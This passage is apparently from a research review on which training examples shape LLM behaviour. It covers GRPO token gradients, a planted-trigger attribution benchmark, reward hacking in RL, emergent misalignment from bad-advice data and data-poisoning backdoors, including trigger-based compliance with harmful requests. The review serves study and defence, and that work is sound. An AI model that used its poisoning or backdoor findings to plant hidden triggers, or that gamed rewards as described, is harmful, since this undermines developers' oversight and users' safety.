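It multiplies the token's gradient by ρ, but drops the token if its probability has already moved far enough in the direction that the advantage favours. With a common limit of 0.2, a token's contribution is

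ρ × A × ∇log π(token), or zero if A > 0 and ρ > 1.2, or if A < 0 and ρ < 0.8

where π is the probability the current model gives to the token. This is ratio clipping. It removes a token's whole gradient, whereas clipping a gradient's norm only shortens it.

Lastly, GRPO averages the contributions. The original version averages within each rollout first, so a token in a short answer counts for more than a token in a long one. Many later versions average over all the tokens at once.

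### Why rare tokens get large updates

As in supervised fine-tuning, a token's gradient on the model's output scores is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. GRPO multiplies this by the advantage and the importance ratio. With the same advantage and ratio, a token the model rarely chooses therefore gets a much larger update than one it almost always chooses.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, extended this result to gradients inside the network. They proved that if each layer stretches or shrinks a gradient only within fixed limits, the length of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − p. These bounds can be very loose. If each of 28 layers can change the length by 10% either way, the upper bound is several hundred times the lower one. They also measured the gradients on the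 weights and found them roughly proportional to 1 − p, which is better evidence than the bounds.

Yang and colleagues also updated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25. The probabilities of all the tokens changed in much the same way as in a full update. Tokens with a probability above 0.75 changed more when the update excluded them than when it used only them. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage became more likely, although the update was supposed to make them all more likely. This test used plain SGD instead of Adam, so the imbalance may be smaller in ordinary training.

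*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient 409% as long as the full gradient, while tokens above 0.8 produced one 50% as long. The gradient from some tokens can be longer than the full gradient because gradients from different tokens can cancel. For example, if some tokens push a weight by +4 and the others push it by −3, the total is +1, so the +4 is 400% of the total.

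Averaging could also inflate the 409% figure. A program that computes the rare tokens' gradient separately may divide by the number of rare tokens instead of the number of all tokens. If rare tokens made up 5% of the text, this would make their gradient look 20 times as long, and 409% would mean a real contribution of about 20%. So I think the figure is good evidence that a typical rare token has more effect than a typical common one, but weaker evidence that rare tokens together outweigh the rest.

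The same paper measured the angle between the main directions of each partial gradient and those of the full gradient. The angle was 28° for rare tokens and 43° for common ones, so the rare tokens also matched the full update better in direction. Failed rollouts matched it better than successful ones (28° compared with 41°), which suggests that the model learns more from correcting mistakes than from repeating successes. This isn't settled, since Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which successes mattered more.

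### When common tokens take over

In 2025, two groups gave nearly opposite advice about rare tokens. Yang and colleagues gave these tokens less weight in training, and a 3-billion-parameter model's performance on logic puzzles improved by 36%, though the gain on maths tests was only about one percentage point. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues updated their model only on the tokens with the highest entropy. Many of these are rare, yet the model learned faster and became more accurate.

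*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* points out that Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch of rollouts, while Wang and colleagues made 16. The number of updates matters because ratio clipping affects rare tokens far more than common ones.

Suppose the updates so far have raised a token's output score by 0.25. If its probability was 0.01, it rises to about 0.0128, a ratio of 1.28. That is above the upper limit of 1.2, so GRPO drops the token if its advantage is positive. If its probability was 0.90, it rises to about 0.92, a ratio of 1.02. A token that starts at 0.90 can never pass the limit, because even a probability of 1 would give a ratio of 1.11.

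More generally, for small updates,

variance of ρ ≈ κ² × (1 − p)²

where κ reflects how far the updates have moved the output scores. When the researchers fitted this relationship to real training data, they got an exponent of 1.90 instead of 2, which is close.

On the first update after generating rollouts, every ratio is 1, so GRPO clips no tokens and rare tokens dominate the gradient. As the updates continue, a growing number of rare tokens pass the clipping limits. In a run with 16 updates per batch, ratio clipping removed 35–50% of tokens with a probability below 0.4, but only 5–15% of those above 0.8. Common tokens then supplied most of the gradient.

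This could explain why both groups saw improvements. With two updates, large and erratic gradients from rare tokens can outweigh the rest, so reducing their weight helps. With 16 updates, clipping has already removed many of these tokens. The tokens it removes mostly have low entropy as well as low probability, which means the model gave a different token a high probability. Selecting high-entropy tokens avoids this unstable group.

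The explanation accounts for the gradients better than it accounts for the models' performance. The researchers compared both methods with DAPO, a version of GRPO with a slightly higher upper limit on the ratio. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter model's average scores on six maths tests and a 3-billion-parameter model's scores on an arithmetic puzzle.

| Method | Maths, 2 updates | Maths, 16 updates | Puzzle, 2 updates | Puzzle, 16 updates |
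|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 38.7 | 36.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Less weight on rare tokens | 33.4 | 26.5 | 65.8 | 57.4 |
| Only high-entropy tokens | 35.4 | 35.0 | 70.6 | 73.8 |

Reducing the weight of rare tokens does much more harm with 16 updates, as the explanation predicts. But neither method beats DAPO here, even when each method uses the number of updates that should suit it. On a third task, answering questions about tables, reducing the weight of rare tokens narrowly beats DAPO in three of four comparisons.

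GRPO's ratio clipping already strongly limits the influence of outlying tokens, but it also changes what the model learns. Removing clipping made the gradient about 200 times as long. The clipped gradient was about as long as one computed from fresh rollouts, but the main directions of the two differed by an average of 47°.

### Whether the rare tokens matter

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) provides better evidence than gradient size about which tokens drive reinforcement learning. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check the answer, by mixing their outputs. The original model generated an answer one token at a time. Whenever it picked a token to which the trained model assigned a much lower probability than it did, the trained model picked a replacement.

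Replacing about 10% of the tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. Replacing random tokens raised accuracy much more slowly. Choosing tokens where the original model had high entropy, or where the two models' predictions differed most in either direction, also worked but took more replacements. The direction of the change in predictions therefore identified the important tokens better than its size did.

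This experiment shows where the finished models differ, but not which training tokens caused the difference. The Qwen team tested the cause by training a 7-billion-weight maths model while preventing it from sampling its least likely tokens. Even excluding only the least likely tokens that together held 5% of the probability at each step substantially reduced the model's final performance, and stricter filters reduced it further.

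The filter also prevented the model from exploring unusual solutions, and a model can't be rewarded for a method it never tries, whatever the size of its gradients. A cleaner test would let the model sample freely and then leave the rare tokens out of the update. Yang and colleagues instead left out the common tokens, and performance on the logic puzzles fell sharply. Both kinds of token seem necessary.

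The Qwen team also improved on DAPO by giving rare tokens more weight, but Yang and colleagues had found gains from giving them less. The best weighting probably depends on the task and the training settings, so neither result supports a general rule about tokens with large gradients.

These experiments all test reasoning, where a program can check the answer and a few steps may determine whether it is right. They don't measure honesty, refusal or flattery. A model's tone could depend on small changes to thousands of common tokens, even if its maths performance depends on a few rare ones.

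### A planted behaviour

In October 2026, Nautiyal released BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for whether attribution methods can find the rollouts that taught a model a behaviour. The behaviour is answering with "QZXBT" when a prompt contains the nonsense word "frobnitz". Nautiyal first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ten examples of this, then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts were eligible for a reward bonus of 8 if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

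Nautiyal scored each method by its precision. If 500 rollouts received the bonus, for example, precision is the share of the method's 500 highest-ranked rollouts that received it. Three of the methods used gradient similarity to the behaviour, and a control used only gradient size.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
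| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking steps by gradient size alone did more than four times as well as chance, and beat every targeted method in two of the three runs. This happened because a group with equal rewards has no gradient, and the bonus made rewards unequal. Steps with bonuses therefore tended to have large gradients, while many others had none. The ranking separated steps that trained the model from steps that didn't, so its success is not strong evidence that large gradients identify the important examples.

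Among the early steps that did train the model, every method performed about as well as chance. This was almost inevitable, because the test recorded only one gradient per step, shared by all the rollouts in that step. The result is a reason to read attribution scores cautiously, but it provides little evidence about whether gradient size or direction matters more.

Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each rollout, using fresh responses from a saved version of each model. With a correction for fluency (the probability the model assigned to the whole response), the results differed between runs. Gradient size distinguished responses containing "QZXBT" from the others in runs 1 and 3, with an AUC of about 0.73, but not in run 2. Gradient direction distinguished them only in runs 2 and 3, with an AUC of about 0.63. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the second model, the AUC for direction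 fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. An attribution result from a single run of reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence.

The rollouts with the bonus did cause the behaviour, since removing them reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points in the retraining test described earlier. That test used a very similar setup, with the bonus available throughout training. In the run with the largest fall, the rate was still about 65% without these rollouts, because the ten fine-tuning examples had already taught the model much of the behaviour. The attribution methods therefore mostly failed to identify a real cause.

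Nautiyal did find one signal in all three runs. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone had cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with a target gradient made from the same tokens in the model's real responses. A target made by placing "QZXBT" at the start of a reply gave cosines close to zero or negative, so the result depends heavily on the target's context. These few tokens contribute too little to the gradient of a whole response to stand out.

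This fits the earlier finding on subliminal learning that filtering tokens worked better than filtering entire examples. But the test compares gradients of the same unusual token in different responses, and those gradients should have something in common anyway. Sycophancy has no such token, so it may be much harder to trace with a token-level method.

### Using attribution to filter rollouts

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning than with a fixed dataset because a rollout changes the model, which then generates different rollouts, and these change it again. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring rollouts only for their effect on the current round of training. It multiplies each rollout's gradient by the gradient of a target, such as the expected reward, and removes rollouts with negative scores. It uses PPO, an older algorithm that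 estimates advantages with a second network instead of a group average.

In simple games, the most harmful examples often had the wrong advantage. In one grid game, some bad moves had large positive advantages because the second network had misjudged the position. These examples pushed training strongly in the wrong direction, much like mislabelled pairs in preference training. Across six game and control tasks, filtering out harmful examples cut the rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20–67%, while removing random examples made training worse.

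The examples that taught a behaviour also changed during training. Hu and colleagues traced how a car in a driving simulator learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, almost any rewarded instance of slowing down was influential, regardless of the traffic. Later, the influential examples came from similar traffic situations. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and mostly noise. A single list of important examples for the whole run would hide these changes.

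Hu and colleagues came closest to testing values when they trained a 2.7-billion-weight language model to produce less toxic text. Their filter removed about half of the rollouts, and the model needed fewer than half as many rounds to do better than ordinary training. This shows that many rollouts were unhelpful, but not that a few taught the model to be less toxic. They also acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so the scores don't predict how the final model would differ without a given rollout. In BehaviorTrace, a method based on their framework found none of the responsible rollouts, because it covered only recent ones and the bonus had ended long before.

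*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applied a similar filter to reasoning. Its method, I-PPO, scores each rollout by comparing its gradient with that of a set of human-written solutions. It drops rollouts whose gradients point the opposite way and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. I-PPO significantly outperformed the comparison methods in 36 of 45 tests, covering five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The largest model answered 68% of school maths problems correctly after training with I-PPO, compared with 56% after ordinary PPO.

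Removing half of the rollouts at random did worse. So did keeping the filter but weighting the remaining rollouts equally, so the size of the scores also contained useful information. The filter also removed some rollouts with correct answers, and these were more likely to contain unfaithful reasoning, such as wrong steps that happened to lead to the right result. However, I-PPO uses human-written solutions throughout training and ordinary PPO doesn't, so some of the improvement may come from those solutions. A filter for honesty would need a similar set of trusted answers, and mistakes in that set would affect every update.

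### Rare, extreme rewards

A few rollouts could also dominate because their rewards are extreme. This can't happen when a grader gives only 0 or 1, but many developers use a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. To try to stop the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they usually also penalise the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

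*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that the KL penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. To see why, suppose the starting model produces answers with a reward of at least R with probability e^(−√R). Shifting a small share p of the model's probability onto these answers raises the average reward by about p × R, but adds at most about p × √R to the KL divergence.

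If developers allow a divergence of 0.1, the model can make one answer in 1,000 an answer with a reward of 10,000, which raises the average reward by 10. Or it can make one answer in 10,000 an answer with a reward of a million, which raises the average by 100. The average can grow without limit while nearly all the answers stay the same. If rewards followed a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, switching to rarer answers with higher rewards would bring smaller and smaller gains.

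To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and made its rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This preserves the order of the answers but greatly exaggerates the extremes. The reward kept rising during training, but the scores from a stronger reward model first improved and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability especially heavily, mostly prevented the collapse. Because the heavy tails were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often extreme rewards occur in practice, and Zhang and colleagues note that common reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

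GRPO partly protects against extreme rewards by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of four with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, the outlier has an advantage of 1.5, and it would have the same advantage if its reward were a million. But the outlier still determines almost everything the model learns from the group, because the other three all have advantages of about −0.5 and the model no longer learns that 3 was better than 1.

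### Tracing reward hacking

Safety researchers especially want to trace reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards through an unintended shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the program. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction of training changes sharply in runs where the model reward hacks. The researchers briefly trained the model on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights moved. Restricting reinforcement learning to those directions substantially delayed reward hacking.

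This supports the view that direction matters, but the method acts on whole updates and doesn't identify the rollouts responsible. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients to detect reward hacking, and *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict its onset before training begins.

On broader misalignment, Nautiyal cites Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning with apparently harmless rewards can amplify emergent misalignment. Their model needed about 100 supervised examples before GRPO could teach it the behaviour. As with "frobnitz", the behaviour may therefore be partly due to examples the model saw before reinforcement learning began.

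Under GRPO, the first successful reward hack in a group of 16 rollouts would have an advantage of 3.75 if every other attempt failed, and it would probably contain tokens that the model rarely chose. Once every rollout used the hack, they would all get the same reward and contribute nothing to learning. Most of the learning could therefore happen in a short period, and gradients computed on the finished model would not capture it.

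This is a hypothesis, and it would be hard to test by deletion. A researcher could restart training from just before the hack spread and leave out the first few successful attempts. But the model might soon find the hack again, so the deletion could merely delay it, even if those attempts had taught the model to hack the first time. To prevent that, the researcher would have to keep removing successful hacks or stop rewarding them.

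## What happens when the most influential examples are removed or used alone

In retraining experiments, small groups of examples have been sufficient to produce a behaviour but not necessary for it. In the most detailed experiments so far, 59 examples of bad advice, repeated many times, produced most of the misalignment that the full set of 5,900 did, but deleting the 1,180 most influential examples from the full set reduced misalignment by only about a ninth.

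### Deleting a fifth of the bad advice

Those experiments come from Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. Each dataset had 5,900 training examples, all of them bad. Before this training, the model had been through supervised fine-tuning as an assistant and gave aligned answers to the test questions more than 95% of the time. They trained a LoRA adapter for one pass through the data in batches of 16, or about 370 steps.

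They ranked the examples by EK-FAC score and, separately, by gradient cosine similarity. Then they removed a fifth of the examples, retrained 12 times, and measured how often the new models gave misaligned answers. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. The table gives approximate results for career advice.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
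|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | little change |
| The most influential 20% | 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | 47% |

Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered misalignment by five points, so the other 80% could teach nearly the whole behaviour. The choice of examples still mattered, because two ways of deleting the same number gave results almost 15 points apart. Shorter training can't explain that gap, since both models lost the same amount of data. Repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of training steps also hardly changed the results.

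Deleting the least influential examples had a larger effect than deleting the most influential ones. Although the least influential examples were also bad advice, the model became worse without them. They seem to have diluted the influence of the stronger examples.

The researchers used the same 44 questions to compute influence and to measure misalignment, so the ranking might have been tailored to the test. When they computed influence from only 22 of the questions and tested on all 44, the ranking worked about as well. Rankings computed from one type of question, such as requests for safety advice, also predicted misalignment on the other types.

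### Training on a few per cent

Paulo and colleagues then trained on only small parts of the data. A random 5% (295 examples, or about 18 training steps) produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. Misalignment rates ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% was used.

Almost any 5% of the examples is therefore enough to make the model misaligned, which limits how special the top 5% can be. Even the least influential examples produced a misalignment rate of 20%, far above the original model's. But the choice of examples still mattered a great deal. The spread was 40 points, compared with 15 from deletion, probably because no other bad examples were left to compensate.

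A single pass through 1% of the data (59 examples) caused little misalignment, even with the most influential examples. This may be weak evidence about the examples' influence, because 59 examples fill only four batches and the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps. Training probably ended before the learning rate reached its full value.

To remove this problem, the researchers repeated each small subset until the model had taken as many steps as in the full run. With 1% of the data, the model saw each example about 100 times. Training on the top 1% then produced most of the misalignment seen in the full run, while training on the bottom 1% barely raised it above the starting level. The size of this difference varied between the three datasets.

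This result is the study's strongest evidence that a few examples can shape a model's values. Fifty-nine short pieces of career advice were enough to change how the model answered questions about medicine, relationships and ruling the world. However, repetition gave each example about 100 times its normal share of the training. In the ordinary run, the 59 made up 1% of the data, and the deletion test shows that the model could become misaligned without them. How unusual they are also depends on how well a random 59 would do with the same repetition. A random 295 matched the full dataset in only 18 steps, so a random 59 might also have a large effect.

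### A slope across the whole dataset

Testing only the top and bottom of a ranking doesn't show whether the dataset has a few very harmful examples, a few weak ones and a large uniform middle, or whether the examples vary gradually from weak to strong. Paulo and colleagues therefore sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten groups of 590 and trained separate models on each group.

The top group produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group about 20 points less. Between them, misalignment rose with predicted influence, with a few exceptions. This gradual rise across the groups is evidence against a handful of examples being responsible for the behaviour, because in that case one group should have scored far above nine similar ones.

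Most of the results fit the rule that the misalignment rate depends on the average strength of the examples rather than on their total strength. Suppose the ten groups would each produce a different rate on their own, evenly spaced from 25% to 65%, and a model trained on several groups gets the average of their rates. The full dataset then gives 45%. Deleting the two strongest groups gives 40.6%, and deleting the two weakest gives 49.4%. Deleting random examples doesn't change the rate, and a small random sample gives the same rate as the full dataset. The rule underestimates only the effect of deleting the weakest examples, which was almost ten points instead of the predicted four or so.

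If this rule is roughly right, a small group of examples has very little effect in ordinary training, though training on that group alone could still produce a strongly misaligned model. Even if training on only the top 1% of examples would produce a rate of 65%, replacing them with average examples in the full dataset would lower the model's rate by only 0.2 points.

Part of the slope reflects how well the examples teach models to give bad advice at all. Models trained on the least influential 20% gave misaligned answers to slightly under 80% of questions on the training topic, compared with about 95% for models trained on all the examples. Some low-influence examples may therefore teach both bad career advice and broader misalignment weakly, rather than teaching only the bad advice.

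### What the influential examples have in common

The ten most influential pieces of career advice are mostly absurd. One tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Another tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, and adds that Seattle prohibits networking meetups. Many of the least influential answers are merely unhelpful, such as one that recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Another of the least influential answers suggests practising sales pitches with friends, which is reasonable.

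Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential. One obvious explanation may be that blatantly wrong advice more strongly suggests a malicious or careless assistant. To test this, they had a language model rate every example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with influence, and choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence did.

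An example could look influential because of how it is written rather than the advice it gives. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the prompts in several datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, while keeping the content the same. The format change alone could greatly alter how much misalignment a dataset caused. This comparison was between datasets, so it doesn't show that format explains differences between two pieces of career advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that emergent misalignment is very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. At first, a few good examples appeared to erase the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers normalised the data while preserving its meaning, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

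Gradient size does not seem to be the main factor. Cosine similarity, which ignores it, separated strong examples from weak ones almost as well as EK-FAC did. An example's length and its training loss, which is often high when the gradient is large, predicted little or nothing about the effect of removing it. This evidence is indirect, and a direct test would be to rank the same examples by gradient norm, remove the top fifth and retrain.

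In a small study of refusals, gradient size carried useful information. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, analysed 200 training pairs for a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Half were refusals of harmful requests and half were helpful answers to harmless ones. They scored each pair by how a single simulated gradient step on it changed a simple linear model that predicts refusals from the network's internal features. Dividing each score by the gradient's norm reversed the order they expected between the refusals and the helpful answers, so they used the undivided scores.

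Retraining without the pairs that mainly affected features they weren't supposed to affect raised accuracy modestly, by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on all 200 pairs. The linear model also predicted Llama's behavior poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome.

### Different models, different examples

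An example that strongly misaligns one model may matter much less to another. Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten more Qwen and Llama models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. All became misaligned after training on the bad advice. For every model, deleting its most influential 20% of examples also led to less misalignment than deleting its least influential 20%.

The rankings differed considerably between models. Most rank correlations between models' influence scores were 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some were close to zero or negative on career and education advice. When the researchers trained the same model with different random seeds, the correlations were 0.75 to 0.85, which suggests that randomness accounts for some of the disagreement but not most of it.

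Low correlations could mean that the scores are poor estimates, so the researchers also retrained models using each other's rankings. OLMo's own ranking changed its misalignment more than almost any borrowed ranking did, and the same was generally true of Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Borrowed rankings still had some effect. Rankings were not consistently more similar within a model family than across families, and model size didn't predict similarity either. For example, the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model's ranking had only half as much effect on the 7-billion-weight version as the smaller model's own ranking did.

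Weckbecker and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods for filtering out subliminally learned biases, and these also worked for some combinations of model and bias but not for others. Similarly, results differed between Mistral and Qwen in the insecure-code test by Reddy and colleagues.

An example's influence therefore depends on which model is trained on it, so a developer can't reliably identify the important examples once and reuse the list for every later model. This dependence makes sense if training on an example changes a model only where the example differs from what the model already does.

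### When only half the data is bad

*Concept Influence* seems to show much more concentration. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes. Unlike the career advice, each dataset had half good examples and half bad ones. A language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

Their method changes the behaviour gradient in the influence formula. Researchers first find a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil. They then set

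f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

where a(x, θ) is the model's activation on a test answer x. The value of f is high when the model represents the answer as evil. The influence score then estimates how much each training example strengthened that representation, which reduces the chance of finding examples that merely share words with the test answer.

Deleting the highest-scoring examples lowered the model's evil score on every dataset, and training on only the top 10–20% often produced a more evil model than training on everything. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1% after training on the full dataset and 10% after training on the top-scoring subset. The results were broadly similar for sycophancy and for a Llama model, although insecure code did not misalign Llama.

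Training on the top 20% of examples can produce more misalignment than training on the full dataset even if all the bad examples are equally influential, which weakens the paper's conclusion that a small fraction of examples can dominate misalignment. If half the dataset is good, the top 20% can consist entirely of bad examples, which doubles the proportion of bad data. The good examples may also train the model towards the opposite behaviour. Suppose that each of 50 bad examples pushes the model towards evil by 1, and each of 50 good examples pushes it away by 0.8. The total push is 50 − 40 = 10, but any 20 of the bad examples contribute 20. The average push per example is 0.1 in the full dataset and 1 in the subset, which is ten times as much.

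In a dataset of 100 equally bad examples, any 20 would contribute 20% of the total influence. Mixing good data with bad can therefore make influence look concentrated even when the bad examples are equally influential.

The insecure-code result could come largely from this effect. Researchers could test this by comparing the top 20% with a random 20% drawn only from the bad half. Any remaining difference would show that some bad examples matter more than others. The authors say that some of their bad examples are worse than others, which is plausible given the slope in the advice data.

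Paulo and colleagues also tried a dataset of half good advice and half bad. Training on the least influential 20% caused no misalignment, because nearly all of those examples were good advice. In the dataset of purely bad career advice, the least influential 5% had produced a misalignment rate of about 20%. WildGuard was also much more useful on the mixed data, where it separated good advice from bad almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC). Yet removing the examples selected by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those selected by WildGuard, even though fewer of them were bad. Some bad examples therefore seem to matter more than others, but the difference is small compared with the difference between good and bad examples.

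Rosser and Lee tested their methods on a similar mixture before trying to filter broad assistant traits, where the methods mostly failed. They combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each method to choose which half of the data to remove.

| Method used to remove 6,000 examples | Risky financial examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
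| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model that read each example | 163 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 0 | 0% |

The best method was to read the examples. That works when the harmful half looks different from the rest, which is why content-based methods do so well on mixtures and so poorly on data that contains only bad advice.

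The activation method left more risky advice in the data than EK-FAC did, but the resulting model was only half as misaligned. Perhaps the method removed the financial examples that did the most damage. Retraining with several seeds would show whether the difference in misalignment is reliable. The gap between EK-FAC and random removal is too small to mean much, because chance could easily produce a two-point difference in a test of 800 answers.

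Real fine-tuning sets are also mixtures, but they contain far more than two kinds of example, and few examples are clearly good or bad for a given value. Still, Goodfire found that removing 8% of the pairs from preference data reduced one form of harmful compliance. Many of those pairs appeared to have the wrong answer marked as preferred.

### When the data pulls in both directions

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* studies values in data that nobody designed to be harmful. Its test has 43,960 questions, each forcing a trade-off between two values, such as playfulness and sensitivity about mental health. The researchers use a model's answers to rank 265 values by how strongly the model favours them. They found that OLMo 3 put more weight on safety-related values after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training.

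They then split each dataset by whether an example shifted the model's values in the same direction as the full dataset. Training on all of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, made OLMo's values safer, and training on only the safer half made them safer still. Training on a set of preference pairs about helpfulness made the model less safe, and training on only the less safe half strengthened that change. Training on the opposing half instead changed the model's values less.

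These results resemble the career-advice experiments, where deleting weak examples also strengthened the effect. In both cases the model seems to respond to the overall balance of the data. The researchers tried to predict which values would change by averaging how strongly the training examples point towards each one. A 1% sample gave much the same predictions as the full dataset, which also suggests that the signal is spread across many examples. However, the predictions were only moderately accurate, and much of their success may come from a single tendency to refuse or comply that affects many values at once.

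The post also cautions against reading too much into a ranking. After preference training, OLMo sometimes validated a user's apparent psychosis. The highest-scoring training pair for this behaviour favoured compliance over refusal, and the lowest-scoring pair favoured the reverse. The first pair seems to explain the behaviour, but the ranking doesn't explain why the compliant pairs had more effect. A ranking will also always have a top example, even if that example contributed almost nothing to the behaviour.

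### A contrast from pretraining

Influence can be concentrated in a few examples even when none of them is necessary, and this is easier to see in experiments on a simpler behaviour. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studied induction heads, components that help a language model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. The paper used EK-FAC to estimate how much each pretraining sample strengthened these heads in models with 14 to 160 million weights.

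The influence scores followed a power law, and the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and strings of nonsense. Ignoring the gradients of the most influential samples (at most 10% of the data) delayed the development of induction heads, and duplicating those samples sped it up. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

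Even so, the models eventually reached similar induction scores whether the researchers removed or duplicated the influential samples. Induction heads also continued to develop when the researchers ignored the gradients of a random 95% of samples during the period when the heads normally form. The influential samples affected how fast the heads developed, but the rest of the data could also produce them.

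Influence also transferred between models far better than it did for bad advice. The researchers generated new repetitive text based on the smallest model's top samples and added it to the largest model's training data. This raised that model's induction score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on its own top samples. Repetition is a property of the text, so different models may learn from it in similar ways, while the effect of bad advice may depend more on what the model has already learned about assistants.

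The comparison with values is limited because pretraining usually lasts long enough for the model to learn a delayed ability eventually, whereas fine-tuning often stops after a few hundred steps. An example that only speeds up the learning of a value could therefore affect the finished model, even if longer training on the remaining data would have produced the same value.

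## Whether small amounts of poisoned data work by being outliers

Poisoned data looks like the best case for the view that a few examples dominate training, because a few hundred planted documents can give a model a hidden behaviour even if the rest of its training data runs to hundreds of billions of tokens. Most of the evidence suggests that these documents succeed because they all push the weights in the same direction and the clean data doesn't counteract them, rather than because each one pushes unusually hard. Nearly all of this evidence is indirect.

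The research is mainly about backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger such as an odd phrase, whereas a learned value shows up across many situations. That difference explains much of why a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to create a backdoor.

### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models more data. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

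Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples this took. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

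This follows partly from how training works. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η and batch size B, each example moves the weights by η/B times its gradient, however many other examples the dataset contains. So 250 documents move the weights about as much in a large dataset as in a small one, unless the extra clean data counteracts them.

Two further results suggest that many small updates teach a backdoor more efficiently than a few large ones. When poisoned documents made up a large share of a batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo at a sixteenth of the learning rate, the number of examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. If only the combined size of the updates mattered, it would have risen to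 320.

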